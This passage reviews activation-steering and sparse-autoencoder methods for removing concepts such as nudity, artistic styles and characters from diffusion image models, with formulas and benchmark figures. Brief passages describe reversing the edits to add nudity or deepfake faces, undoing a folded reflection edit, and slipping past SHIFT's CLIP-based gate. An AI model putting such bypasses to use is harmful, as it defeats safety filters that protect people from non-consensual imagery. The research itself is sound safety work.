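CASteer can remove a concept that the prompt doesn't name, because it measures the concept in the activations. Gaintseva and colleagues tested this with Mickey Mouse, using prompts such as "A mouse from Disneyland". They compared CASteer with SPM, which trains a small add-on to the model for each concept. In 185 comparisons, human judges thought CASteer had removed Mickey better 84% of the time and SPM 2% of the time. In the rest, they thought both had removed him completely.

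The vectors also transfer fairly well. Gaintseva and colleagues used vectors from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in version 1.5, where clipping reduced the NudeNet count from 485 to 9. In another test on version 1.4, they used the first denoising step's vectors at every step. With clipping, this raised the count from 7 to 10, which fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that directions stay consistent across timesteps. Without clipping, however, the count rose from 12 to 27.

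For SDXL, they used this consistency to save time by computing the vectors with SDXL-Turbo, a fast version that needs only one denoising step, and applying them at every step of the full model. A complete set for nudity took 28 minutes to compute on a single older graphics card.

### Which layers to steer

Gaintseva and colleagues also tried editing layers outside cross-attention, but this ruined the images. Editing the keys and values inside cross-attention, which come from the text alone, left the images intact but was less effective than editing the cross-attention layers' outputs. It lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy to 62.8, while editing the outputs lowered it to 48.7.

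They give a mathematical argument for preferring the outputs to the text embedding. For small changes, the effect of an edit δe to the embedding on all cross-attention outputs together is approximately

$$\Delta h = G\,\delta e$$

where G is a matrix that depends on the prompt and the current latent. Anyone who can edit the outputs directly can produce any Δh that an embedding edit can produce. The reverse holds only if G can produce every possible Δh, which is very unlikely because the outputs contain separate numbers for every patch and layer. For example, an edit to the outputs can change a figure's torso and leave the beach alone, while an edit to the embedding affects every patch that attends to the edited tokens.

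So the best possible edit to the outputs is at least as good as the best possible edit to the embedding with the same size limit. This doesn't prove that CASteer finds a good edit. CASteer uses one direction per layer and step, which is a tiny part of what the argument allows, so a well-chosen embedding edit could beat it. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

Steering a single cross-attention layer had almost no visible effect, consistent with the modest results from the bottleneck. Steering only the last 36 layers of SDXL was enough to remove Van Gogh's style, and it changed other painters' pictures less than steering every layer did, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.12 instead of 0.19. It wasn't enough to remove Snoopy, whose CLIP score fell only to 57.2, compared with 48.7 when every layer was steered. This may be because a style depends mostly on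 texture, which the later layers can still change, while a character's shape depends on the whole network.

### Removing several concepts

An operator who wants to remove two concepts can apply two steering vectors in turn, but the second edit may partly undo the first. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and β = 1. Removing the first from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Removing the second then leaves (−1.92, 1.44), whose component along the first vector is −1.92 instead of zero.

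Gaintseva and colleagues therefore adjust the vectors to be at right angles to each other. In this example, the second vector becomes (0, 1), and removing it no longer affects the amount of the first concept. With vectors for nudity and Snoopy adjusted this way, the NudeNet count with clipping was 15, compared with 7 with the nudity vector alone. For related concepts, they sometimes use the average of the vectors instead.

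### Adding a concept

Changing the sign of the edit adds a concept. The formula for amplification is

$$c_{\text{new}} = c + \alpha\,s$$

When CASteer adds a concept, the amount α is constant, unlike in removal. Adding in proportion to the dot product would have no effect on an image that didn't already contain the concept. With s = (1, 0) and α = 3, the activation (0, 4) becomes (3, 4).

Gaintseva and colleagues show pictures in which they added an apple, a hat, clothes or happiness this way. They found that different concepts needed different values of α. Their pictures show that amplification can work, but they give no measurements of how often it does. Li and colleagues used the same operation in the bottleneck. Stable Diffusion failed to draw "an elephant wearing glasses" correctly, but succeeded once they added a vector for glasses. Their anti-sexual vector is also a form of amplification,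 since it adds a safe concept instead of subtracting an unsafe one.

Steering can also replace one concept with another in a single step. If the prompt pairs contrast an apple with a pear, the steering vector points from pear to apple, and a reflection with β = 2 turns apples into pears. Gaintseva and colleagues show this for Snoopy and Winnie-the-Pooh, cats and giraffes, and caterpillars and butterflies.

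The same mathematics would let someone with access to the model add nudity to pictures that would otherwise have none. Gaintseva and colleagues warn that people could use such edits to insert celebrities' faces and make deepfakes. A prompt filter can't be reversed like this, since switching it off only restores the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Folding the edit into the weights

The unclipped edit multiplies each activation by a fixed matrix. With I as the identity matrix, the formula can be written as

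$$c_{\text{new}} = (I - \beta\,s s^{\top})\,c$$

According to Gaintseva and colleagues, the last operation in each cross-attention layer of SDXL and SANA is also a matrix multiplication, $c = W h$, where W holds some of the model's parameters and h is the layer's internal result. Two successive multiplications can be combined into one, so an operator can compute a new weight matrix in advance and store it in place of the old one:

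$$W_{\text{new}} = (I - \beta\,s s^{\top})\,W$$

For s = (1, 0) and β = 2, the matrix in brackets reverses the sign of the first row of W and leaves the second row alone:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If h is (1, 1), the old weights give (3, 4) and the new ones give (−3, 4), exactly as in the earlier example. The new model takes no longer to run than the original. (The paper prints this formula without β, which corresponds to β = 1, although its experiments use β = 2.)

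Folding works only if the edit doesn't use clipping, because whether clipping applies depends on the patch, and a fixed matrix applies the same transformation to every patch. Each layer must also use a single vector for all denoising steps, since the weights don't change between steps. SDXL and SANA meet this second condition because their vectors come from one-step models.

The effect of removing clipping depends on the model. At β = 2, the NudeNet count in SDXL is 27 without clipping and 26 with it, so folding would work almost as well. In SANA, the count is 9 without clipping and 2 with it. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version with single-step vectors and no clipping left 27 detections, compared with 7 for the full method.

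A steering edit folded into the weights is hard to distinguish from weight editing. Like UCE, it changes the parameters permanently with a closed-form calculation, so anyone who downloads the model gets the edit too, with no steering code to switch off. The remaining difference is that CASteer finds the change by measuring a direction in the activations, then adjusts the weights to match.

The permanent edit can be reversed when β = 2. The matrix is then a reflection, so anyone who knows s can multiply the weights by it again and recover the original model, apart from rounding errors. With β = 1, the edit removes the component along s from that layer's weights, and nobody can recover it from the modified weights alone. The stronger setting for suppressing nudity is therefore the easier one to undo. For SDXL and other open models, the difference hardly matters in practice because the original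 weights remain available to download.

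## Steering with sparse autoencoder features

A steering vector can contain more than the concept it stands for. Steering with CASteer's vectors for "hat", for example, produced images of only women. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions differently. It first learns to break activations into thousands of separate features, and an operator then picks those that match the unwanted concept. Concept Steerers uses this method in the text encoder, while SAeUron and its successors use it in the denoiser, where features can reflect the forming image as well as the prompt.

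### Why one number mixes several concepts

In the layers that SAeUron edits, the activation at each patch is a vector of 1,280 numbers. A model that can draw almost anything needs far more than 1,280 concepts, so it uses each number for several of them. Researchers call this polysemanticity. Changing a single number to remove nudity therefore also changes the other concepts that depend on it.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers to represent three concepts. It can space their directions evenly, with (1, 0) for horses, (−0.5, 0.87) for beaches and (−0.5, −0.87) for nudity. The first number changes when any of the three is present, so it can't identify any of them by itself, but taking the activation's dot product with each direction can. A patch with two units of beach has the activation (−1, 1.74), and its dot products with the three directions are about −1, 2 and −1. Setting the negative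 values to zero leaves (0, 2, 0), which correctly shows two units of beach and no horses or nudity.

This works only if few concepts are present at once. For example, adding one unit of nudity to the same patch gives (−1.5, 0.87), and the dot products become about −1.5, 1.5 and 0, so the nudity disappears from the reading. A layer with 1,280 numbers has much more room, so concepts interfere with each other less, but they can still interfere.

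### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE learns its directions from data. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, use one with 20,480 features, which is 16 for every number in the activation. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature values z:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one feature's direction, and its dot product with the activation is that feature's score. The top-k rule keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the scores are (0.3, 4.1, −0.2, 1.7), the result is (0, 4.1, 0, 1.7). SAeUron sets k to 32, so it describes each patch with only 32 of the 20,480 features.

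The decoder then rebuilds the activation from these few features:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each active feature's column by that feature's value and adds up the results, so a column can serve as a steering vector.

Training minimises the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

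The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $L_{\text{aux}}$, measures how well dead features alone could reconstruct the activation, and reducing it brings them back into use. Cywiński and Deja count a feature as dead when it hasn't been active for 10 million training examples. The weight α is 1/32.

This loss doesn't refer to concepts, but researchers hope that an SAE with so few active features will reconstruct activations best if each feature represents something that recurs across images, such as fur, brickwork or a face. Features often do represent such things, and the later methods try to correct the cases where they don't.

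During training, Cywiński and Deja apply the top-k rule to a whole batch of patches, so a detailed patch can use more than 32 features and a plain one can use fewer. The SAEs used more features near the centre of the image, where the subject usually is.

### SAeUron

Cywiński and Deja worked mainly with UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing concepts that covers 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles. It includes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on these objects and styles. To decide where to put the SAEs, they switched off the denoiser's cross-attention blocks one at a time. Switching off one block damaged the objects most, and switching off another almost removed the style, so they trained a separate SAE for each of these two blocks.

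Cywiński and Deja collected training data from 81,600 short prompts, recording each block's output at all 50 denoising steps. Each output is a grid of 16 by 16 patches, and each patch is one training example, so each block supplied about a billion examples. Each SAE covers all 50 steps. Training took 28 hours for objects and 59 hours for styles on a single graphics card. The finished SAEs failed to reproduce 18% and 20% of the variation in the activations.

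The next task is to find the features that represent the concept. For each feature i and step t, SAeUron compares the feature's average value on images with the concept, $\mu_i^{+}$, with its average on images without it, $\mu_i^{-}$:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity. Suppose the averages of all features add up to 40 in each set of images. A feature that averages 4 on images with nudity and 0.1 on the others scores 0.1 − 0.0025, or about 0.098. A feature that responds to people in general might average 6 and 5. It is more active on images with nudity than the first feature, but it scores only 0.15 − 0.125 = 0.025 because it is almost as active on the other images.

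SAeUron selects the features with the highest scores. One feature per step was enough for each artistic style, and objects needed 1.9 on average. Cywiński and Deja checked in several ways whether these features matched their concepts. Maps of where the features were active showed butterfly features on the butterflies and a "bricks" feature on the brick pattern. GPT-4o described the features for rabbits as responding to faces and ears. A simple classifier using only the selected features could also identify the object at most steps. For this test they used activations from the denoiser's predictions made without the prompt, so the features must have reflected the forming image rather than the text.

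To remove the concept, SAeUron multiplies the selected features by a negative number:

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} \gamma\,\mu_i^{+}\,z_i & \text{if } i \text{ is selected and } z_i > \mu_i \\ z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here γ is a negative multiplier that the operator chooses for each concept, and $\mu_i$ is the feature's average over all the sample images. The comparison with $\mu_i$ protects patches that contain little of the concept, much as clipping does in CASteer. The decoder turns the altered features back into an activation, and SAeUron adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The whole edit is therefore

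$$x_{\text{new}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

This is activation steering along the columns of the selected features. Unselected features contribute nothing to the difference, so they keep their values.

The push can be very large. If a feature averages 2 on images with the concept and is 3 at some patch, a γ of −1 changes it to −6 and a γ of −20 changes it to −120. CASteer's reflection would change 3 to −3. Cywiński and Deja describe the factor $\mu_i^{+}$ as a normalisation, but the formula multiplies by it instead of dividing, which strengthens the push on features that already have high values. They used a γ of −1 for every style and between −1 and −30 for objects.

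UnlearnCanvas measures removal and retention with image classifiers. Removal succeeds when the classifier no longer detects the target concept in images whose prompts name it. Retention is the share of images in which the classifier still detects the other concepts.

| SAeUron removes | Target removed | Others of the same kind retained | Other kind retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
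| An object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

The last column covers objects when the method removes a style, and styles when it removes an object. Removing objects is harder, and it damages the style of nearly a quarter of the images.

The SAE's training data also needs to include the concept. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, it removed 99.8% of those styles and 51.0% of the others. This limits one advantage of the method, that a single SAE can remove many concepts without retraining. The method slows generation only slightly. Cywiński and Deja reported an overhead of 10% of generation time, and later papers measured between 2% and 3%.

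### One feature or two hundred

An SAE can also spread one concept over many features, which researchers call feature splitting. This makes the concept hard to remove because an operator has to find all of those features. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAeUron needed 205 features to remove nudity. A person can judge what one or two features represent, but checking 205, including how they behave in combination, is harder. The claim that SAE steering is interpretable is therefore much weaker for nudity than for artistic styles.

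SAEmnesia uses labels to gather each concept into one feature. The labels require no extra work because they come from the prompts: an image generated from a prompt about a bear gets the label "bear". The method starts with an ordinary SAE and finds the feature with the highest score for each concept, using SAeUron's formula. It then continues training with an additional loss. For every concept present in a training example, the main part of this loss is

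$$-\log \sigma(v)$$

where v is the score of the concept's assigned feature before the top-k rule, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts v to a number between 0 and 1. If v is 0, the loss is 0.69. If v is 3, it is 0.05. Training therefore makes the assigned feature respond strongly whenever its concept is present. Further terms discourage unnecessary activity and keep object features from rising and falling together with style features.

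The results are sensitive to the balance between these terms. Cassano and colleagues gave the labelled loss a weight of 3, because the model produced only white images with a weight of 10. With a weight of 3, the highest score for "flowers" rose from 0.017 to 0.040, so one feature held more of the concept than before.

Having a single feature per concept simplifies the search for good settings. For SAeUron, an operator might try 7 multipliers with each of 30 feature counts, or 210 tests per concept. SAEmnesia needs only 7 tests. In Cassano and colleagues' tests, SAEmnesia also removed more of the target objects than SAeUron (94.7% compared with 87.2%) and retained more of the other objects and the styles. When they tried to remove nine objects at once, SAEmnesia removed 92.4% of them and SAeUron removed 64%. However, SAEmnesia's average retention score fell to 60.9% in that test, so removing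 many concepts together did a lot of damage even with separate features.

To remove nudity, they trained an SAE on activations from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 COCO captions. They then counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in images generated from the I2P prompts. The last column of the table leaves out armpits, bellies and feet.

| Method | Features steered | NudeNet count | Without armpits, bellies and feet |
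|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 743 | 362 |
| SAeUron | 205 | 18 | 8 |
| SAEmnesia | 1 | 47 | 18 |
| SAEmnesia | 2 | 9 | 5 |

With one feature, SAEmnesia did worse than SAeUron, so its central idea of one feature per concept did not quite work for nudity. Cassano and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little nudity for a single feature to capture it. They used a second feature because the SAE's training included only two prompts about nudity, "naked man" and "naked woman". Two features are still far easier to inspect than 205.

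The difference between 18 and 9 detections is small, as is the difference from CASteer's 7 in a separate experiment. On nudity counts alone, SAEs have no clear advantage over CASteer's steering vectors, and they require far more training. Their possible advantages are that one trained network can handle many concepts and that an operator can see what the edit will change.

### Features that related concepts share

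A single feature can also belong to several related concepts. Sharing features helps an SAE reconstruct activations with few of them, but it means that removing one concept can damage the others. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing "dogs in cartoon style" with SAeUron also degrades flowers in cartoon style. Removing nudity could similarly degrade many related concepts, such as swimwear, bare arms and people in general.

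SAEParate trains the SAE to give different concepts different patterns of features. Unlike SAEmnesia, it lets a concept use several features, as long as the overall pattern is distinctive.

It first summarises the feature values of a whole image as one vector. A plain average over patches would mostly describe the background, so SAEParate weights each patch by how much the denoiser's cross-attention links it to the concept's words. For "dogs", the patches that form the dog count most. It then scales each summary to length one, giving a vector $u_i$, and adds a contrastive loss. For an image i and another example j of the same concept, the loss is

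$$-\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(u_i \cdot u_k / \tau)}$$

The sum covers all the other examples in the batch, and τ is 0.07. The loss is low when $u_i$ is much closer to examples of its own concept than to the rest. Suppose the batch contains one other dog, with a similarity of 0.9, and one cat. The loss is 0.69 if the cat's similarity is also 0.9, but only 0.06 if it is 0.7, because the small τ amplifies the gap. SAEParate gets matching examples by pairing activations of the same concept from neighbouring denoising steps.

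SAEParate also adds a hidden layer to the encoder, because a single matrix multiplication has limited ability to separate overlapping concepts. In a smaller experiment on objects, the method worked best with both changes. An ordinary SAE averaged 84.1% across removal and retention. The contrastive loss alone raised this to 90.2%, the hidden layer alone lowered it to 80.6%, and the two together raised it to 95.2%.

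In the examples Kim and colleagues show, object concepts no longer shared any selected features. The benefit was greatest when the task was to remove a particular object in a particular style while preserving everything similar.

| Method | Target combination removed | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated combinations retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
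| SAEmnesia | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

This comparison somewhat favours SAEParate. SAeUron learns its features without labels, but for this test Kim and colleagues trained SAEParate with labels for the combinations and reserved at least a fifth of every batch for the ones they intended to remove. They also had to adapt SAEmnesia to a task it was not designed for. A service that wants to remove something it did not anticipate would probably see a smaller gain.

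Better separation makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate. With equal training, the share of variation that the SAE failed to reproduce rose from 17.2% to 21.7%, though the CLIP score of the images stayed about the same. SAEParate can also treat nude men and nude women as separate concepts, which are harder to separate than dogs and flowers.

### Good detectors, poor controls

All three methods assume that a feature which identifies a concept also works well for removing it. Cassano and Renzulli, who led the work on SAEmnesia, now dispute this. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026), they and their colleagues argue that SAE features detect concepts well but that steering with them damages images.

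Their evidence for detection resembles that of Cywiński and Deja. They marked the patches where a concept's features were active. The marks were more scattered in the early steps, when the latent was still mostly noise, and became concentrated on the object as denoising progressed.

One test of control compared the denoiser's activations with and without steering for the 20 objects of UnlearnCanvas. A denoiser's later layers learn to process the values that its earlier layers normally produce, so training does not prepare them for values outside that range. At its median multiplier, SAeUron pushed 27.6% of activation values outside the original distribution. The activation vectors also became much longer, with some reaching a length of 1,000 instead of the usual 100 or so.

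The multiplication formula makes such values likely. The SAE's decoder has learned to combine feature values that are almost always positive, and steering gives it large negative ones. CASteer's reflection preserves the activation's length, so it should be less prone to this problem, but Cassano and colleagues didn't test it.

They then measured how often the images had visible artefacts. A vision-language model classified an image as bad if it contained a large blob that didn't match the surrounding style, was mostly a single colour, or showed a ghostly shape on a flat background. Besides SAeUron and SAEmnesia, they tested G-SAE, a supervised design they adapted from work on language models, and an existing SAE for SDXL-Turbo. The last column gives the artefact rate for their proposed alternative, which replaces patches instead of steering them.

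| SAE | Values outside the original distribution | Images with artefacts, steering | Images with artefacts, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

These figures are all for removing objects, not nudity. Without any removal, the rate was 2% for the Stable Diffusion model and 1% for SDXL-Turbo.

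The automatic judge seems to have missed many artefacts in steered images. Eighteen people examined 150 images and, by majority vote, found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's steered images, while the judge had flagged 39.5% of them. They found artefacts in 10.0% of the images made with replacement and in none from the unmodified model.

Artefacts also cast doubt on the removal scores. If steering turns a horse into a grey smear, the classifier will not recognise a horse, so UnlearnCanvas counts the image as a success. In Cassano and colleagues' example with horses, weak multipliers left the horse partly visible and strong ones ruined the picture. The SAEmnesia paper had already used a multiplier of −1 and steered only the last 25 denoising steps to reduce artefacts in its sample pictures.

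Two details could make SAeUron look worse than it is. The SAEmnesia paper tested SAeUron with multipliers averaging −21 over the 20 objects, whereas Cywiński and Deja's published values average about −12. The later paper reports the same accuracy for SAeUron as the SAEmnesia paper, so it probably used the stronger multipliers too. The later paper's formula for SAeUron also omits the step that adds back what the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the code omits it too, imperfect reconstruction may have caused some of the damage. Neither detail is likely to explain an artefact rate of 57%, and the other three SAEs have similar rates.

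Cassano and colleagues cite comparable results from language models, in which SAEs steered worse than much simpler methods.

### Replacing patches instead of steering them

If SAE features are better at finding a concept than at removing it, one can use them only to find it. Cassano and colleagues' alternative, patch embedding replacement, flags a patch when any of the concept's features exceeds its average value there. It then overwrites the flagged patch's activation with one from elsewhere in the same image:

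$$x_p^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} x_q & \text{if patch } p \text{ is flagged} \\ x_p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where q is a patch chosen at random from those without a flag. If the features flag a horse in a meadow, the horse's patches receive activations from the grass and sky, and the denoiser continues from there. The method repeats this at each denoising step. It has no steering strength to tune, because a patch is either replaced or left alone. If the whole image has flags, it uses random noise.

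Every replacement is an activation that the denoiser has just produced, so its values are normal, but it may not suit its new position. A piece of sky could end up in the middle of a meadow, for example, which may be one reason why artefacts remain in 16.3% of images. Copying the nearest unflagged patch, which would probably fit the surroundings better, removed fewer objects than choosing one at random, perhaps because patches next to a horse still contain traces of the horse.

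Those traces also affect how large the flagged area needs to be. With SAeUron's features, replacing only the flagged patches removed the object in 49.1% of cases. Extending the area by one patch in every direction raised this to 85.4%, close to the 87.2% for steering. With the extended area, style retention was 86.6%, compared with 74.1% for steering, but retention of other objects was lower, at 81.1% compared with 85.6%.

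People compared pictures made with SAEmnesia's features by steering and by replacement. They preferred replacement in 885 of the 927 judgments that favoured one side, and rated both pictures as bad in another 231 judgments.

The gains varied by object. With SAeUron's features, the artefact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute differences between objects to how well the SAE detects each of them. For SDXL-Turbo, the low artefact rate of 8.0% means little, because both steering and replacement usually left the target object in place, and the classifier still recognised it in about 86% of the images.

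The lack of improvement for humans is a bad sign for nudity, which always involves a person. Replacing a horse with more meadow is fine, but a service that removes nudity usually wants to keep the person and add clothes. Activations from a wall or a beach don't represent clothes, so substituting them could erase parts of the figure instead of dressing it.

Nudity counts on I2P don't show clearly whether replacement or steering works better. With SAeUron's features, the NudeNet count was 21 for replacement and 18 for steering, a negligible difference. With SAEmnesia's features, replacement lowered the count from 47 to 27 with one feature and from 9 to 7 with two. Cassano and colleagues report the same CLIP score and FID for both methods, so those figures don't help to compare them.

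Their artefact rate for nudity removal is more informative. Steering with SAEmnesia's single feature left artefacts in 98% of the images, and replacement reduced this to 39.7%. NudeNet can't detect a body in a picture that is mostly a grey blob, so some of the fall from 743 detections to 47 must come from ruined images. The same doubt applies to the count of 9 for two features, which required a multiplier of −600.

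## Steering in diffusion transformers and video models

CASteer needs cross-attention layers, which many newer image models don't have. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image together, so the steering vector has to be applied somewhere else.

### Text and image in the same layers

The denoiser in these models is a multimodal diffusion transformer, a stack of blocks that all process the same set of tokens. Some tokens represent patches of the image, and the others start out as the prompt's text embedding. For a 1024 by 1024 pixel image, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium passes 4,096 image tokens and either 154 or 333 text tokens through 24 blocks.

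In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same text embedding. In a multimodal transformer, the text tokens change from block to block, just as the image tokens do. Each block computes queries, keys and values for both kinds of token and joins them into single lists:

$$Q = [Q_{\text{text}};\,Q_{\text{image}}], \qquad K = [K_{\text{text}};\,K_{\text{image}}], \qquad V = [V_{\text{text}};\,V_{\text{image}}]$$

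It then runs one attention operation over everything. A patch might give 0.3 of its attention weight to the words and 0.7 to other patches, and the output is a single vector that mixes the two. CASteer edits the output of a layer that carries only prompt information, and here no such output exists. (Some diffusion transformers, including SANA, do keep separate cross-attention layers, which is why CASteer works on them.)

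FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters and two kinds of block. The first 19 are double-stream blocks, which use separate weights for text and image tokens and combine the tokens only during attention. The later, single-stream blocks process all tokens with the same weights. The prompt enters the model in two ways. T5 encodes it as the text tokens, and CLIP, a smaller encoder, summarises it as one vector that adjusts the computation in every block.

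These models also use rectified flow. During training, the network receives points on the straight line between a noise sample $D_0$ and a real latent $D_1$, and learns to predict the velocity from the noise to the latent. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step along the predicted velocity.

### SHIFT

*SHIFT*, released in April 2026, edits the text tokens as they leave each of FLUX's double-stream blocks, after the block has added its update to them. Steering only the update would leave in place any part of the concept that the tokens already contained when they entered. Suppose a number in a text token enters a block as 1 without the concept, and the block adds 2 to make 3. With the concept, the number enters as 4, and the block adds 5 to make 9. Subtracting the difference between the updates, which is 3, from 9 leaves 6. Subtracting the difference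 between the sums, which is 6, gives 3, the value without the concept.

This argument covers one block in isolation. SHIFT edits all 19, so later blocks receive tokens that earlier edits have already changed, and the right strength has to come from experiment. In tests, steering the attention output instead removed about as much nudity, but FID on COCO captions was 33.9, compared with 31.8 for the chosen site and 31.6 for the unmodified model. (Another table in the paper gives 68.7 for the attention version.)

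SHIFT computes its steering vectors from pairs of prompts, as CASteer does, with 135 pairs for nudity, but it computes a separate direction $v_{\ell,j}$ for every token position j in every block ℓ. In the version that steers attention outputs, separate directions lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.3 to 15.9, while one averaged direction lowered it only to 22.8. This improvement is a little surprising, since the tenth token of a new prompt is rarely the same word as the tenth token in the training pairs.

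SHIFT subtracts $\alpha v_{\ell,j}$ from each text token and then restores the token's original length. The strength α depends on the prompt:

$$\alpha = \gamma\,\eta\,c, \qquad c = \text{clip}\big(\cos(e_{\text{prompt}}, e_{\text{concept}}),\,0,\,\delta\big), \qquad \eta = \text{clip}\Big(\tfrac{1}{1-p} - 1,\,0,\,20\Big)$$

The factor c is the gate, which compares CLIP's summary of the prompt with its summary of the word "nudity". In the formula, "clip" means keeping the value between the two limits. The factor η comes from a small classifier in each block that estimates the probability p that the text tokens still contain the concept.

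With γ = 225, δ = 0.15 and p = 0.5, η is 1. A prompt with a cosine of 0.04 gets a strength of 225 × 0.04 = 9. A cosine of 0.2 exceeds the limit of 0.15, so the strength stops at 225 × 0.15 = 33.75, and a negative cosine gives no steering. If p rises to 0.8, η becomes 4 and the first prompt's strength rises to 36. Without the upper limit on c, the edit could remove the whole person when a prompt is openly about nudity. SHIFT also subtracts a steering vector from the CLIP summary that enters every block.

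| Model | Source of vectors | No steering | SHIFT | Best weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | Same model | 612 | 105 | 342 |
| FLUX.1 dev | Same model | 605 | 152 | 173 |
| FLUX.1 dev | FLUX.1 schnell | 605 | 156 | 173 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Same model | 267 | 29 | – |

The table gives NudeNet counts on I2P. In FLUX.1 schnell, two thirds of the original detections were of buttocks, feet, armpits and bellies. SHIFT reduced detections of the remaining classes, exposed breasts and genitalia, from 200 to 34. Its lead over weight editing in FLUX.1 dev is weak evidence, because the weight-editing figures come from an earlier paper's experiments. In all three models, SHIFT barely changed the CLIP score on COCO captions.

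Schnell is a distilled version of FLUX.1 that makes an image in 4 steps, compared with 28 for dev in these tests. Schnell's vectors work almost as well in dev as dev's own because the nudity directions computed separately in the two models have an average cosine similarity of 0.71. CASteer used vectors from a distilled model to save time, but SHIFT saves almost no time this way because it needs activations only from the first denoising step, which takes about half a second per prompt in either model. However, an operator running both models can use one set of vectors.

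The gate trades some safety for image quality. Without it, the count in schnell fell further, to 85, but FID rose from 31.9 to 32.3. The gate also depends only on the text, which gives SHIFT one of the weaknesses of a prompt filter. Only 72 of the I2P prompts refer to nudity in any form. In FLUX.1 dev, SHIFT removed about 90% of the detections from those prompts and still removed about 73% from the rest.

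*SHIFT* includes no tests against attackers who adapt to it. The gate would be an obvious target, because it relies on CLIP while the denoiser receives the detailed description through T5. A prompt with a harmless-looking CLIP embedding could switch the edit off while its T5 embedding still led the model to produce nudity.

### Steering toward a safe substitute

Subtracting a concept doesn't specify what should replace it. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (Li, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this with pairs of phrases that contrast an unwanted concept with a chosen alternative, such as "a photo of Taylor Swift" and "a photo of a Caucasian woman". Instead of subtracting a vector, the method adds one that points from the unwanted concept to the alternative.

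To choose where to measure the vector, they added random noise to the output of one block at a time in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Noise in an early block made the image unrecognisable, noise in a late block changed only small details, and noise in a middle block changed the subject, such as Taylor Swift's face. They therefore measure the vector in block 10, halfway through denoising. They use only the text tokens that differ between the two prompts, sum them, and average the difference over all pairs.

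However, adding the vector only in block 10 has almost no effect. In a test on five famous people, the unmodified model scored 0.602 on a celebrity detector. The scores below are from the same test after steering, along with an automatic rating of how attractive the images look.

| Blocks that receive the vector | Celebrity score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| One middle block | 0.625 | 5.52 |
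| Several early blocks | 0.322 | 5.27 |
| Several middle blocks | 0.547 | 5.54 |
| Several late blocks | 0.647 | 5.50 |
| Blocks 3 to 10 | 0.020 | 5.52 |

Steering the early and middle blocks together worked far better than steering either group alone. Steering only the early blocks sets a new layout, but the middle blocks still use the original words, so their output conflicts with that layout. By the middle blocks, it is too late for steering alone to change much. Leaving the first two blocks unsteered kept the overall layout mostly intact.

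Steering lowered the NudeNet score for nudity from 0.739 to 0.220 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 0.359 to 0.023 in FLUX.1 dev. These scores come from 100 prompts written by GPT-4o and aren't counts of body parts, so they can't be compared with SHIFT's results. A negative prompt lowered the score to 0.296 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, almost as much as steering did, but had no effect in FLUX (0.364). Li and colleagues also tested steering in FLUX on four existing sets of adversarial prompts, and the score stayed below 0.06 on each.

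Their method has no gate and adds the same vector for every prompt. This may be why the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 0.329 to 0.299 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 with nudity steering, a larger loss than SHIFT's. In FLUX it fell only from 0.319 to 0.316.

### Which blocks and which steps

| | SHIFT | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the vector is measured | Every steered block | Block 10 |
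| When it is measured | First step | Halfway through denoising |
| Where it is applied | All 19 double-stream blocks (FLUX) | Blocks 3 to 10 (Stable Diffusion 3.5) |
| When it is applied | Every step | Every step |
| Vector for each text token | Different for each position | The same for all |
| Strength | Depends on the prompt | Fixed for each concept |

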